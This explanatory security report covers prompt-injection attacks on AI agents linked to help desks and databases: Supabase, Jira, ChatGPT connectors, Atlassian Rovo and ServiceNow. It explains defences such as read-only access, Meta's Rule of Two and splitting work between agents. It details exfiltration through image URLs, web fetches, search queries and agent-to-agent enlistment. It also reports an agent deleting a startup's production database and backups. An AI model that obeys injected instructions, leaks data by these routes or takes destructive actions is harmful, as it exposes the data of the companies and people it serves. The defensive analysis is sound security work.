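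Waizel and colleagues also describe, but did not demonstrate, an attack that steals nothing at first. An attacker takes over a business partner's email account and files a feature request. When a product manager uses an agent to answer it, the agent adds a comment with a link to a fake internal page to every open Jira issue. An engineer who opens the link the next day gets malware. Restricting what the agent can read wouldn't prevent this, since it doesn't need to read anything secret. The company would have to restrict where the agent can write, for example to the ticket it is answering.

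### Which of Supabase's controls would have stopped the theft

One of the settings for Supabase's connector is read-only mode. In this mode, the agent's queries run under a database account that can't change anything, and the connector turns off its other tools for making changes. This would have stopped the demonstration, because the agent couldn't have added a message to the ticket.

The agent could still have read the tokens and sent them out through any other outbound path it had. Supabase says that prompt injection remains its main concern even in read-only mode.

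Project scoping limits the agent to one of a user's projects. It wouldn't have helped in the demonstration, because the tickets and the tokens were in the same database. It would protect tokens kept in a separate project, and it reduces the damage an attacker could do to a user with many projects.

A third setting lets the user turn off groups of tools. Supabase puts its tool for running database queries in the same group as its tools for listing tables and changing their structure. The query tool reads both tickets and tokens, so turning off the group would also have stopped the developer from getting the list. The groups are more useful for removing tools the task doesn't need, such as those for publishing code to Supabase's servers.

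Users also have to choose these protections. Supabase recommends read-only mode and project scoping, and its dashboard generates a connection address that includes them. But its basic setup example uses an address with neither, which gives an agent access to every project in the user's organization.

Other defences depend on the model or the person using it. Supabase's connector wraps query results in a warning to the model not to follow commands inside them. The company tested this on weaker models, which are easier to fool, and experimented with a second model that looks for dangerous content. It concluded that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and it now describes the warnings as "not foolproof" in its documentation.

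Most programs that use the connector, including Cursor, ask the user to approve each tool call. In the demonstration, a developer who wanted a list of tickets could have noticed a request to read a table of tokens. Supabase advises users to keep these prompts on, but warns that people tire of them and that part of a request may be off screen. But Waizel and colleagues note that a bot or automated integration can start the agent's work in Jira Service Management, and then nobody would see a prompt unless the company built one into the process.

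Supabase's firmest advice is never to connect an agent to production data, the live data of a running service. If the tokens in the database are fake, stealing them achieves nothing, whichever outbound path an attacker uses. But this also rules out the developer's task, because a test database doesn't have the latest support tickets. The advice suits someone building a ticketing app but doesn't help someone who wants an agent to handle real tickets.

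For that job, the most promising item in Supabase's 2025 plans was a connector for PostgREST, software that lets apps reach a database over the web. Supabase said the connector would use an app's existing permissions and row-level security rules. If those rules let support staff read tickets but not tokens, an agent logged in as a member of the support team would have the same limits. Supabase now offers the connector for apps that want to connect their own users. It would still let an agent copy one customer's message into another customer's ticket, since the support team can read both.

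Supabase also planned access tokens limited to particular tools and data. It tells users who create a token for automated tests to give it only the permissions it needs. But users who have to register an application by hand must give it write access to everything on the list, because the connector doesn't yet support narrower permissions for such applications.

### What Atlassian and Cato recommend

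In an undated note to customers about the risks of MCP, Atlassian calls connecting an agent to its products "a customer-elected action" and says that AI models are highly susceptible to unexpected instructions. It recommends giving an agent only the access and tools it needs, requiring human approval before any action that changes data, checking the source of every tool, and logging what the agent does. Atlassian announces no change to its products in the note.

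Human approval of the agent's changes would stop the Cato attack if the engineer reviewing the draft comment noticed that it contained internal data and remembered that the person who filed the ticket could read it. Approval could also stop the malicious comments in the partner scenario, where a request to comment on every open issue ought to look strange. But it doesn't limit what the agent reads, so it provides no protection if data can leave without a change to a ticket.

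The advice on least privilege is sound but leaves the hard decision to the customer. The engineer's permissions may already be the minimum for the engineer's job, and the agent needs fewer only because it is working on one ticket from one outsider. Logging helps a company find out what it lost but doesn't prevent the loss, because the attacker can read a comment as soon as the agent posts it.

Waizel and colleagues recommend a rule that blocks or raises an alert for any connector call that creates, adds or edits something, which Cato's own product can enforce. Blocking these calls would have stopped both the theft and the partner scenario, but it would also stop every automatic reply. An alert lets the replies continue but may come too late. The rule also doesn't check who can read a ticket, so it treats a comment in a private finance queue the same as a reply to a stranger. Adding that check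 would allow the comment and block the reply.

Coding agents that read Jira tickets have the same weakness. On August 1, 2025, Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs showed that an instruction injected through a Jira connector could compromise Cursor, according to Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025). Snyk Labs uses the term "toxic flow analysis" for the study of such combinations of untrusted input, sensitive data and agent actions.

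### Demonstrations and real losses

General Analysis and Cato staged their attacks to expose a weakness, and neither reported a theft from a real company. Supabase said in September 2025 that there had been no reported incident of a customer losing data through its MCP connector. That is some reassurance about one product in the connector's early months, but a theft of this kind would be easy to miss. The agent has a valid credential, the database or help desk accepts every request, and the stolen data sits in an ordinary-looking ticket.

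In June 2025, the project-management software company Asana announced that a bug in its MCP connector had exposed customers' data to other organizations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*. Asana could fix that bug, but the thefts in the two demonstrations don't depend on a software fault.

### When a ticket leads to destroyed data

An agent that can write to a database as well as read tickets can also destroy data. Migdal (2026), in *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket*, describes a controlled demonstration by Eve Security, a security vendor. A developer asks Cursor to make the fix described in a ticket in Linear, a ticketing tool for software teams. The agent loads a skill (a reusable file of instructions) for handling such tickets. One instruction is to delete a table of insurance claims, and the agent deletes it.

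The harmful instruction was in the skill, so screening tickets for injected text would have missed it. Comparing audiences wouldn't have helped either, because nobody learned anything they weren't supposed to know. The agent's standing write access to the production database made the deletion possible. Migdal recommends a security product that judges the intent behind each action and asks a person about risky ones. A read-only database account would have prevented this deletion more simply, without depending on a correct judgement.

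A similar loss has happened outside a demonstration, with no attacker involved. In 2026, Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent had production-level access to the company's cloud provider, Railway, and erased the database and its backups in nine seconds. According to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, the founder said that Railway's setup allowed the deletion without confirmation, and Railway later said it had restored the data.

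### How often prompt injection succeeds against current models

Models have become much better at resisting injected instructions since the 2025 demonstrations. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, based on figures Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026. OpenAI publishes the share of attacks that a model resists, so the table shows 100% minus OpenAI's scores.

| Model | Test conditions | Attacks that succeeded |
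|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, single attempts, no added safeguards | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent with safeguards | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General test by Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | General test by Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | General test by Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.6% |
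| Claude Opus 5 | General test by Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection, through outside content | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct injection | 0.01% |

The browser figures for Opus 4.8 come from VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged*. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the other Claude results, including those from the security firm Gray Swan. The OpenAI scores, dated October 7, 2026, come from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

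The rate for indirect attacks is the relevant one for a company with a ticket agent, because a ticket reaches the model as outside content. GPT-6 Sol failed far more often on indirect attacks than on direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 also succeeded more often through tools and external content.

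The companies' figures don't show whose models are safer. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 in four kinds of setting and used an attacker that adapted its attempts. OpenAI reported only one result for GPT-5.5, released in the same season, and that result was for known attacks against connectors. VentureBeat points out this difference, which matters because a model may do better against attacks its developer already knows than against new ones. The Gray Swan rates are also for 15 attempts, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

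The result of zero in 129 browser scenarios is impressive, but if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true rate of up to about 2.3% would still be consistent with it at the usual 95% confidence level. The test also used a browser agent in Anthropic's own software. A company that connects the same model to a help desk through other software may not have the same safeguards, which lowered the rate from 31.5% to 0.5% for Opus 4.8.

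A rate of 2.87% could still be too high for a help desk that accepts tickets from strangers, because filing another ticket takes an attacker almost no effort. If every malicious ticket had an independent 2.87% chance of success, 24 tickets would give the attacker slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9713²⁴ ≈ 0.50). Real attempts aren't independent. If one ticket fails, a similar one will probably fail too, and staff may notice a run of strange requests. But an attacker can also learn from failures, which would make later tickets more likely to work.

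A newer model isn't always more resistant. In OpenAI's connector test, 0.2% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4-thinking and 3.7% against its successor, GPT-5.5. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that resistance to indirect injection improved with Anthropic's more recent changes. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and their rates may differ again. A company that relies on the model's resistance therefore has to check the rate at every upgrade, while an agent that can't open the table of tokens won't leak it, whichever model it runs.

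## How read-only assistants sent data out in ChatGPT and Atlassian Rovo

In the Supabase and Jira demonstrations, the stolen data left in a ticket, so an agent without write permission could not have leaked it that way. But an agent can also send data out with tools meant for reading. To open a web page, a program sends the page's address, which can include extra text, to a server whose owner can usually see the full address in a log. If an agent adds a line from a payroll file to the address of a page on a stranger's site and opens the page, the stranger can read that line in the log, even though the agent has changed nothing in the company's own systems.

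### An image address that carried keys out of Google Drive

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a 2025 demonstration of a data leak through ChatGPT. OpenAI had recently added connectors that let ChatGPT search a user's files in Google Drive, SharePoint and other services. In the demonstration, an attacker hides an instruction in a document, and a user uploads the document and asks for a summary. Following the hidden instruction, ChatGPT searches the user's Google Drive for API keys, which are credentials that let software use a service, and puts them in the address of an image in its reply. The user's browser requests the image as soon as the reply appears, which sends the keys to the attacker.

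The user doesn't have to click anything after uploading the document. Zenity says a malicious employee could plant hidden text in many of a company's documents and wait for colleagues to upload one.

The attack needed only permission to search and read the drive, so a review of the connector's permissions would have found nothing wrong. The attack sent the data out through a display feature of the chat window, which an administrator might not think of as a permission.

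OpenAI knew that images could leak data, so ChatGPT already checked whether an image address was safe before displaying the image. This check blocked Zenity's first attempt, but the researchers found an address that passed. Under a stricter rule, ChatGPT would not load any outside image whose address the model had written. This would sometimes block a harmless image, but it wouldn't depend on telling safe addresses from dangerous ones.

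### Search queries that pass data between connectors

OpenAI also restricted the tools that outside developers could offer to ChatGPT's deep research mode, in which an agent often works for more than ten minutes without supervision. Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* reports that a custom connector had to offer exactly two tools, search and fetch. This kept the agent away from tools that directly change or delete data. Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who writes the blog, built a connector that followed the rule and logged everything ChatGPT sent to it.

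Rehberger added his connector to ChatGPT alongside Linear, a ticketing tool, and asked for a table of all open issues. ChatGPT read the Linear tickets and put sensitive information from them into its queries to his connector. In one query, it combined details of a live service and its credentials from several tickets. An agent uses a search tool only to retrieve data, but whoever operates the tool receives the query.

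Rehberger planted instructions in a ticket and in his connector's description to make a leak more likely, so his test doesn't show how often one would happen by itself. Data can also leave without an attacker. According to OpenAI documentation he quotes, ChatGPT can use information from connectors in its web searches, and he found that those searches went to Bing and Shopify. He had also left an instruction in a Linear ticket by mistake after testing another product. It influenced the research, and ChatGPT seemed to start looking for a Slack tool to post a message.

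Suppose a finance employee asks an agent about a supplier that the invented company is three months late in paying. The agent reads the finance file, then searches the web for the supplier's name and its policy on customers who are three months late. The search may well improve the answer, but it also reveals to the search provider that the company is behind on its payments. Software that looks for injected instructions wouldn't catch this leak, because no instructions were injected.

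Users can see in a side panel which tools ChatGPT called and what it sent, but only after the data has gone. Rehberger advises against connecting sensitive and untrusted sources in the same research run. The company could instead use one run to search the web without access to the drive, and a second to read the drive with web tools turned off. The employee can give the first run's public findings to the second without sending anything private back. But the second run can't look up anything new it finds in the files.

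### A request to organise tickets in Rovo

Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, searches and answers questions across Jira, Confluence (Atlassian's wiki software), and other apps a company connects. It can also take actions, so it isn't read-only, but neither of the attacks researchers disclosed in 2026 needed Rovo to change a ticket or a page.

*Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, by the AI security firm PromptArmor, demonstrates the first. A user uploads a guide with a hidden instruction, on managing a ticket backlog, and asks Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, as the task requires. It then adds the contents of tickets and documents to a URL on the attacker's website and opens that URL with its web page retrieval tool. The attacker reads the contents in the website's logs. A user who returns to the chat later sees Rovo's suggested ticket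 updates and no trace of the leak.

PromptArmor calls this a zero-click attack. The Hacker News (2026) considers the label imprecise, because the user still has to give Rovo the file and make a request. Rovo opened the address without requiring anyone's approval, which matters more for a company's defences than the label does. Many systems require approval for actions that change something, and retrieving a page doesn't appear to change anything.

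PromptArmor says the instruction could also arrive in content other than a file that Rovo reads, such as a support ticket. An outsider could then start the attack as in the 2025 Jira demonstration, but without needing Rovo to reply. This weakens the otherwise effective safeguard of letting an agent write internal notes while leaving replies to employees. If the agent can open any web address, it can send data to the outsider without posting anything.

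The organisation in the demonstration had turned off web search for Rovo. In an announcement about web search for its agents, Atlassian says that agents "will stay strictly internal" when the setting is off. PromptArmor found that the setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but left the tool that opens search results. An administrator could easily have mistaken the setting for a general block on web access.

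PromptArmor also noticed that Rovo displays images from addresses the model writes, the same feature used to leak the keys in ChatGPT. It didn't demonstrate a full attack on Rovo through images, but a company can't assume that removing the page-opening tool would be enough to stop data from leaking.

### A link that started the same kind of leak

In *RovoBlast* (2026), the data security company Varonis found that an attack could also start with a link to Rovo's chat that contained an attacker's request. When a signed-in user clicked the link, Rovo ran the request without a warning, as if the user had typed it. Rovo could then collect anything the user was allowed to see. Varonis identified Rovo's research agent, which browses websites over several steps, as a way to send the data out.

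The official record is on Bugcrowd, a platform where companies pay researchers for reports of security flaws. *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, a report by loacker, demonstrates how to take a private API key from a Confluence page and send it out through an image address. The researcher also tried the technique on Jira and on data from connected SharePoint and Outlook accounts.

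The dates come from the two researchers' reports:

| | PromptArmor's attack | Varonis' attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the user does | Uploads a file and makes an ordinary request | Clicks a link while signed in |
| Report to Atlassian | May 23, 2026 | November 4, 2025 |
| Atlassian's response | Thanks and a case number on May 25, 2026 | Accepted the report and paid $6,000 on January 6, 2026 |
| Follow-ups by the researchers | June 4 and July 29, 2026 | None listed |
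| Publication | August 5, 2026 | July 2026 on Bugcrowd |
| Fix | None confirmed | July 8, 2026 |

Atlassian took eight months to fix the link flaw, including six after it had accepted the report. It made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The researcher confirmed that the fix worked.

The fix stops a link from starting a request automatically, and according to loacker, crafted links no longer make Rovo carry out the attacker's instructions. The report doesn't mention any change to the ways Rovo can send data out. Four weeks later, PromptArmor wrote that its own attack still worked. Any way of sending data out that remains open is useful to an attacker who finds another way to give the assistant instructions, and there are many when an assistant reads files, tickets and connected apps.

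The Hacker News found no update to PromptArmor's report by August 8, 2026, and neither disclosure describes an attack on a real organisation. Both attacks could reach only what the signed-in user could see, a limit Atlassian designed into Rovo. David Cross, Atlassian's chief information security officer, writes in *New 'Rovo: Atlassian's Secure AI Architecture Whitepaper v2'* that Rovo always follows the permissions of its user and never those of the person who created the agent. This is a real advantage over a Slack agent that gives everyone in a channel its builder's access, but it doesn't help when the data is sent to an outsider.

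### What Atlassian's settings cover now

As of December 1, 2026, Atlassian's *Manage web access for Rovo* describes two administrator settings, both on by default. Web access controls whether Rovo can open public web pages, and Web search controls whether it can search for them. Web search requires Web access, but not the reverse, so an administrator who turns off only Web search leaves Rovo able to open public pages, which is the situation PromptArmor exploited.

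Turning off Web access should remove the tool PromptArmor used, but Atlassian doesn't mention that attack or confirm that the switch stops it. An administrator can test this safely by turning the switch off, asking Rovo to open an unused address on a web server the company owns, and checking the server's log. If the log shows a request, the path is still open. The administrator should repeat the test with an image, because the user's browser may load it, and a switch that controls Rovo's own requests might not affect the browser.

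Atlassian also warns that connected tools may keep working when web access is off. Users can narrow a single conversation themselves. Atlassian's *Configure Rovo Chat's output* lists switches for web results and company knowledge, and a filter for individual apps. These help a careful user, but a company can't rely on every employee to set them before each question.

Another option is to turn Rovo off where the most sensitive work happens, but blocking it in one app may not keep that app's data out of Rovo's answers. According to Atlassian's *Manage Rovo access*, if administrators block Rovo in Jira Service Management but leave it on in Jira, the shared chat and search features remain available on that site. Rovo can also use data from every app on a site if AI is active for at least one of those apps. Suppose the invented company's HR team handles its requests in Jira Service Management.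 Blocking Rovo there would remove the AI features the HR team sees in that app, but an answer that an HR employee requests from Jira might still draw on HR tickets.

Varonis recommends keeping Rovo out of legal, HR and finance systems entirely, disconnecting unused apps, and turning off browsing agents that teams don't need. As with the tokens in the Supabase demonstration, the agent can't leak data it can't read, even if the company has overlooked a way for data to leave. Atlassian has announced a control in its Guard Premium product that will block confidential data from entering Rovo through prompts or connected sources. This would also keep data from the agent, provided the control recognises it as confidential.

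### Every way out of a "read drive, write tickets" agent

The paths by which data can leave through the invented company's ticket agent depend on the agent software, the ticketing tool and the programs people use to read tickets. The agent's label, "read drive, write tickets", suggests only one path, a ticket comment, but that may not be the only one. The table lists the paths to look for, though the exact settings vary between products.

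| Outbound path | How data leaves | Setting or network rule that closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Link in a comment | A reader clicks the link, or a program loads it to show a preview | Remove links to unapproved sites before posting, and turn off automatic previews |
| Image in a chat or comment | The reader's browser loads the image | Block outside images, or limit the sites they can come from |
| Web fetch | The agent opens an address | Remove the tool, or block the agent's traffic to all but approved sites |
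| Search query | The search provider receives the agent's words | Turn off web search, including in any research mode |
| Notification | The ticketing tool emails the comment | Leave the comment text out of emails, and stop the agent from adding recipients |
| Attachment | The agent copies a file into the ticket | Deny the agent permission to attach files |
| Another connector | The connector's operator receives a query or a message | Disconnect it, or use it only in runs that can't read the drive |

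One missed path matters so much because the reader-set rule has to count everyone who could receive data through any of these paths, not just the ticket's readers. If the agent can only comment on a sales employee's ticket, 900 files pass, as before. If it also has a tool that opens any web address, its possible readers include anyone who runs a website, so no unpublished file passes, even if the company closes every other path. The rule also counts paths the agent could use but never does. That caution seems reasonable when a stranger can file a ticket and influence what the agent does next.

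A company that runs the ticket agent on its own servers can use its firewall to block requests to all but a few approved sites. If a vendor runs the agent, as Atlassian does with Rovo, the requests normally start on the vendor's machines and don't pass through the company's firewall. The company then depends on the vendor's settings, so it should ask the vendor which tools each setting removes.

Images and links need a different rule because the request comes from the reader's device. The company can configure its employees' browsers but not its customers', so it is safer to remove outside images and unapproved links before the comment enters the ticket. A site should be approved only if outsiders can't read its logs, however well known the site is.

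According to PromptArmor, Rovo had no protection against opening web addresses that it had put together itself. Instead of removing the web-fetch tool, a company could let its agent open only addresses that a user typed or that appear on a fixed list, with no changes allowed. Addresses from uploaded files and tickets shouldn't count, because an attacker may have written them. Even if the agent opens one of those addresses unchanged, its choice of address can reveal information, just as Denning's implicit flows reveal a value that a program never copies.

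Notifications are easy to overlook because the agent doesn't send them. Many ticketing tools email each new comment to the person who filed the ticket and to anyone following it. Some of those people may forward their mail or receive it through a shared address. Deleting a bad comment, even a minute later, doesn't remove the emailed copies. If the email contains only a notice of the new comment, readers have to open the ticketing tool to see the comment, and the tool checks whether they still have access.

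An attachment can disclose far more than a written reply. An agent that answers a question about one supplier by attaching the whole payments spreadsheet reveals every other supplier's payments too. A link to the file on the shared drive is usually better, because the drive checks the file's access list and only people with access can open it. The link can still reveal the file name, which is a problem if the name itself is sensitive, such as "Redundancies, March".

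The invented company could close all seven paths in the table and still have an agent that answers internal tickets from the 900 open files. It would lose help with questions that need the web, such as the meaning of an error message from a new printer. A separate agent with no access to the drive could look those up, as long as the ticket agent can't send it text from the files.

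## Segmentation between agents and the ServiceNow case

An agent that can't open a restricted file or send an email may still be able to ask another agent to do it. Segmentation divides systems or agents so that a failure in one cannot reach the others. In November 2025 AppOmni, which sells security software for business apps, described how, without segmentation in ServiceNow, text in one ticket led an agent to enlist another agent with more tools.

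### How a ticket enlisted a second agent

Agents on Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI platform, can find each other and share work even if nobody has placed them in the same workflow. AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One reads and summarises incident tickets. The other can read, create and update records in many of ServiceNow's tables, including tickets. Only an administrator could use the channel where they ran.

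Costello then created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, and filed a ticket as that user containing an injected instruction. When the administrator had the summarising agent process the ticket, that agent got the record-keeping agent to copy the contents of another ticket into it. The user could then read those contents, although ServiceNow's access lists blocked them from opening the other ticket directly. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

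By default, Now Assist agents run with the permissions of whoever started the conversation. Here the administrator had started it, so the record-keeping agent could open almost anything. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email data out.

Three default settings made the link between the agents possible, and changing any one would have broken it:

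- The language models that ServiceNow offered for these conversations supported agent discovery.
- ServiceNow put agents published to the same channel in the same team, often without users realising it.
- ServiceNow marked each published agent as discoverable.

The attack also needed tools that ran without approval. AppOmni recommends supervised mode for any tool that changes records or sends email, so that a user reviews each action first. Administrators should also check the system-wide property that, if turned on, makes all of an agent's tools run without approval when any one of them does. It is off by default.

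ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. Costello agreed that it "isn't a bug in the AI" (The Hacker News, 2025), but he found that alarming. ServiceNow has a point, since agent discovery is only useful if agents can find each other. But by default, publishing two agents to one channel combines their permissions, whether or not the administrator meant to.

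AppOmni's main structural advice is to put agents in separate teams, each with only the agents that one task needs. The summarising agent in the demonstration would then have had no other agent to enlist. This wouldn't help if the administrator asked the record-keeping agent to update the attacker's ticket, because that agent can read the injected text, open the other ticket and copy its contents by itself. Separate teams therefore work best when the agents in them also have narrow permissions. AppOmni acknowledges that an attacker could still use whatever the agents in one team can do. It also recommends monitoring agents for unexpected actions. AppOmni (2025) announced a product for this in the same month, but the settings can be changed without it.

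### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick test of which permissions to keep apart. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

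If a task needs all three properties, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the company should use another reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C also includes changing data, so the rule covers an agent that deletes a database as well as one that leaks it.

The ServiceNow case shows why a company should apply the test to a whole team of agents. The summarising agent read an untrusted ticket with an administrator's access, but it would have passed on its own because it had no tool for changing records. The record-keeping agent had that tool, so the two agents together would have failed.

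The invented company's ticket agent has all three properties, just as it met every condition of the trifecta. Under Meta's rule, the company would have to remove one property or check each reply, for example by having an employee approve it.

Meta allows an agent to change its properties partway through a session if the change blocks the attack. For example, an agent could research a supplier on the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens a finance file. The change has to be permanent because any injected text from the web is still in the agent's context.

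Starting a new session clears the agent's context but leaves its earlier notes in the ticketing tool. Suppose an agent reads a stranger's ticket and writes an internal note about it, and a new session with access to HR files then reads the note. The note can carry the stranger's instruction into the new session, even though that session never opened the ticket. The company should therefore treat anything an agent writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted too.

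Meta's original diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, liked the rule but objected to this label for agents that take untrusted input (A) and can change things (C), because they may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, not only private data. An agent without B could therefore write only where it can't do serious damage, such as in an isolated test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

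Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but makes the rule much stricter for ticketing tools. Employees act on what the IT department tells them, so the ticket queue is arguably a sensitive system itself. An agent that reads strangers' tickets and answers employees would then have all three properties even without access to the shared drive. The stricter rule seems right for an agent that tells people where to reset their passwords, but it would be excessive for one that answers questions about the canteen.

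Willison still considered the rule the best practical advice available at the time. He cited a paper in which researchers bypassed 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, with success rates above 90% for most of the defences. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes.

### One agent to read and another to write

A common way to keep these properties apart is to have one agent read and another write. Guidance published in 2026 by the Five Eyes countries' security agencies also recommends separate reader and actuator roles. At the invented company, the reader could open tickets and files but not post anything, while the writer could post replies but not open the drive.

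Splitting the work between a reading agent and a writing agent adds a step, but information can still get from the file to the ticket because the writing agent still needs content for the ticket. If the reading agent sends it a paragraph about a late payment to a supplier, the writing agent can post that paragraph, and everyone who can read the ticket can then see what was in the finance file.

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement. A central agent, the orchestrator, divided requests between one agent that queried a staff database and another that sent emails. The database agent could read a private table of social security numbers only when a privileged user was asking. The attacker lacked that access but could place an instruction in the public table. When a privileged user later asked an innocent question, such as which department a colleague worked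 in, the database agent read the instruction and fetched the private numbers. Its answer then led the orchestrator to have the email agent send the numbers to the attacker.

Four of the five models tested leaked at least once. In the harder version, where the attacker didn't know how the database was laid out, GPT-4.1 mini leaked about once every 7 to 9 queries, depending on the size of the database. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked once every 14 to 20, and GPT-4.1 once every 34 to 56. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked in this arrangement. These are 2025 models, and newer ones resist injection better.

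A resistant model in one role didn't make up for a weak one in another. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the other agents, the system leaked once every 6 to 16 queries. GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the injected instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so Claude received what looked like an ordinary message from another agent.

Using more agents didn't reliably help either. Naik and colleagues also tested an attack that copied the private numbers into the public table without needing the email agent. GPT-4.1 leaked once every 167 to 250 queries when the database agent worked alone, but once every 42 to 63 queries when an orchestrator directed it. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked a little less often with the orchestrator.

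Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, gave each of six agents that analysed financial documents only the tools for its role, and enforced this limit outside the model. No agent could then use a tool outside its role, but attacks through messages between agents still succeeded 31% of the time, the same rate as before. These figures are the highest across GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, all older models.

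Signing each message and recording its sources reduced that rate to 2.8%. Signatures should stop an attacker from forging messages, but they identify only the sender, and an agent that has followed an injected instruction would still sign its message. The record of earlier sources may be more useful, if the receiving agent's software refuses messages that draw on a stranger's ticket.

### What a fixed list of categories lets through

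The company can narrow the channel by letting the reader send only a choice from a fixed list. Suppose the list has 16 categories, such as "password reset" and "printer fault", and staff have written a reply for each. The reader picks a category and the writer posts the matching reply. Each choice carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so 1,000 tickets carry at most 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph.

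An attacker who can influence the reader could still use the categories as a code. The table shows how many tickets are needed to pass a 128-bit secret key this way.

| What the reader may send for each ticket | Most bits per ticket | Most bytes over 1,000 tickets | Tickets needed for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 125 | 128 |
| One of 16 categories | 4 | 500 | 32 |
| One of 16 categories, 4 urgency levels and 8 departments | 9 | 1,125 | 15 |
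| A whole number from 0 to 999,999 | 19.9 | About 2,490 | 7 |
| 1,200 characters of plain text, at 8 bits each | 9,600 | 1,200,000 | 1 |

With 16 categories, the attacker would have to file 32 tickets, get the reader to follow the code each time, and see every reply. A limit on tickets per person would slow this down, and staff might notice the odd replies. The 4-bit maximum holds only if the reader always answers and its timing reveals nothing. If the reader can stay silent, it has a 17th option, and a deliberate delay can also carry information.

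Even a single bit can do harm, for example by revealing whether a colleague is about to leave. The company should therefore choose categories that describe the request rather than what the agent found in a file, so that "printer fault" is allowed but "employee leaving" isn't.

A fixed list also stops the reader from passing on an injected instruction. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built agents on this principle. One agent reads the untrusted text. It may send only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list to a second agent, which decides what to do. They compared these systems with ordinary agents on three tasks:

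| Task | What the reading agent could send | Tasks completed, ordinary → restricted | Attacks that succeeded, ordinary → restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a product online | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each customer review | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Arranging a meeting by email | Time slots from a list | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Fixing a software bug | The type of bug, the size of the fix and places in the code | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

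The restriction did not hurt performance when a score or a time slot contained what the deciding agent needed. In bug fixing, where the written report mattered more, the agent completed about a third fewer tasks. A help desk gets requests of both kinds. "Password reset" is enough to choose the right reply, but if a laptop crashes only when its owner connects it to the screen in one meeting room, "hardware fault" leaves out the details needed to solve the problem. The writer also couldn't explain an answer or ask a useful follow-up question. The company can recover some of this detail by adding fields, but each one widens the channel between the agents.

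Jacob and colleagues designed their restrictions to block instructions, not to protect secrets. A reader that can open HR files could leak a salary as a whole number, so it shouldn't be able to send just any number. Their meeting agent avoids this problem because the agent that reads a stranger's emails never sees the user's private calendar. Their guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who persuades the reader to choose a false value, such as the highest urgency for a trivial ticket. The researchers needed considerable testing to decide what the bug-fixing agent should be able to send. CaMeL and FIDES instead isolate untrusted text within one system.

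### Separate agents for separate audiences

Dividing agents by audience lets them keep writing full sentences. The invented company could have three:

| Agent | Files it can read | Where it can write | Who can read its replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 900 | The general IT queue | 60 IT staff and the employee who filed the ticket |
| Finance | 1,150 | A private finance queue | 40 finance staff |
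| HR | 950 | A private HR queue | 8 HR staff |

Each agent can quote anything it reads, because everyone who sees its replies is allowed to open the same files. An injected instruction in the general queue might produce a misleading reply, but it couldn't extract a finance file. The general agent can't open one, and it can't pass the request to the finance agent as long as the company keeps the two agents in separate teams.

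The company has to maintain three accounts, and people still have to answer questions that cross departments, such as one about an expense claim. The separation also fails if anyone connects the groups. For example, if the HR team lets its agent read the general queue to spot questions about parental leave, text written by strangers can reach an agent with access to HR files.

### Finding indirect links with an influence graph

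*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find such connections. The company draws a graph with an arrow from agent U to agent V if U could significantly influence V. The two agents must have a meeting point, which is either a place where U can write and V can read, or a way for them to message each other directly. A measure called the span (Φ) must also reach a threshold θ that the company chooses.

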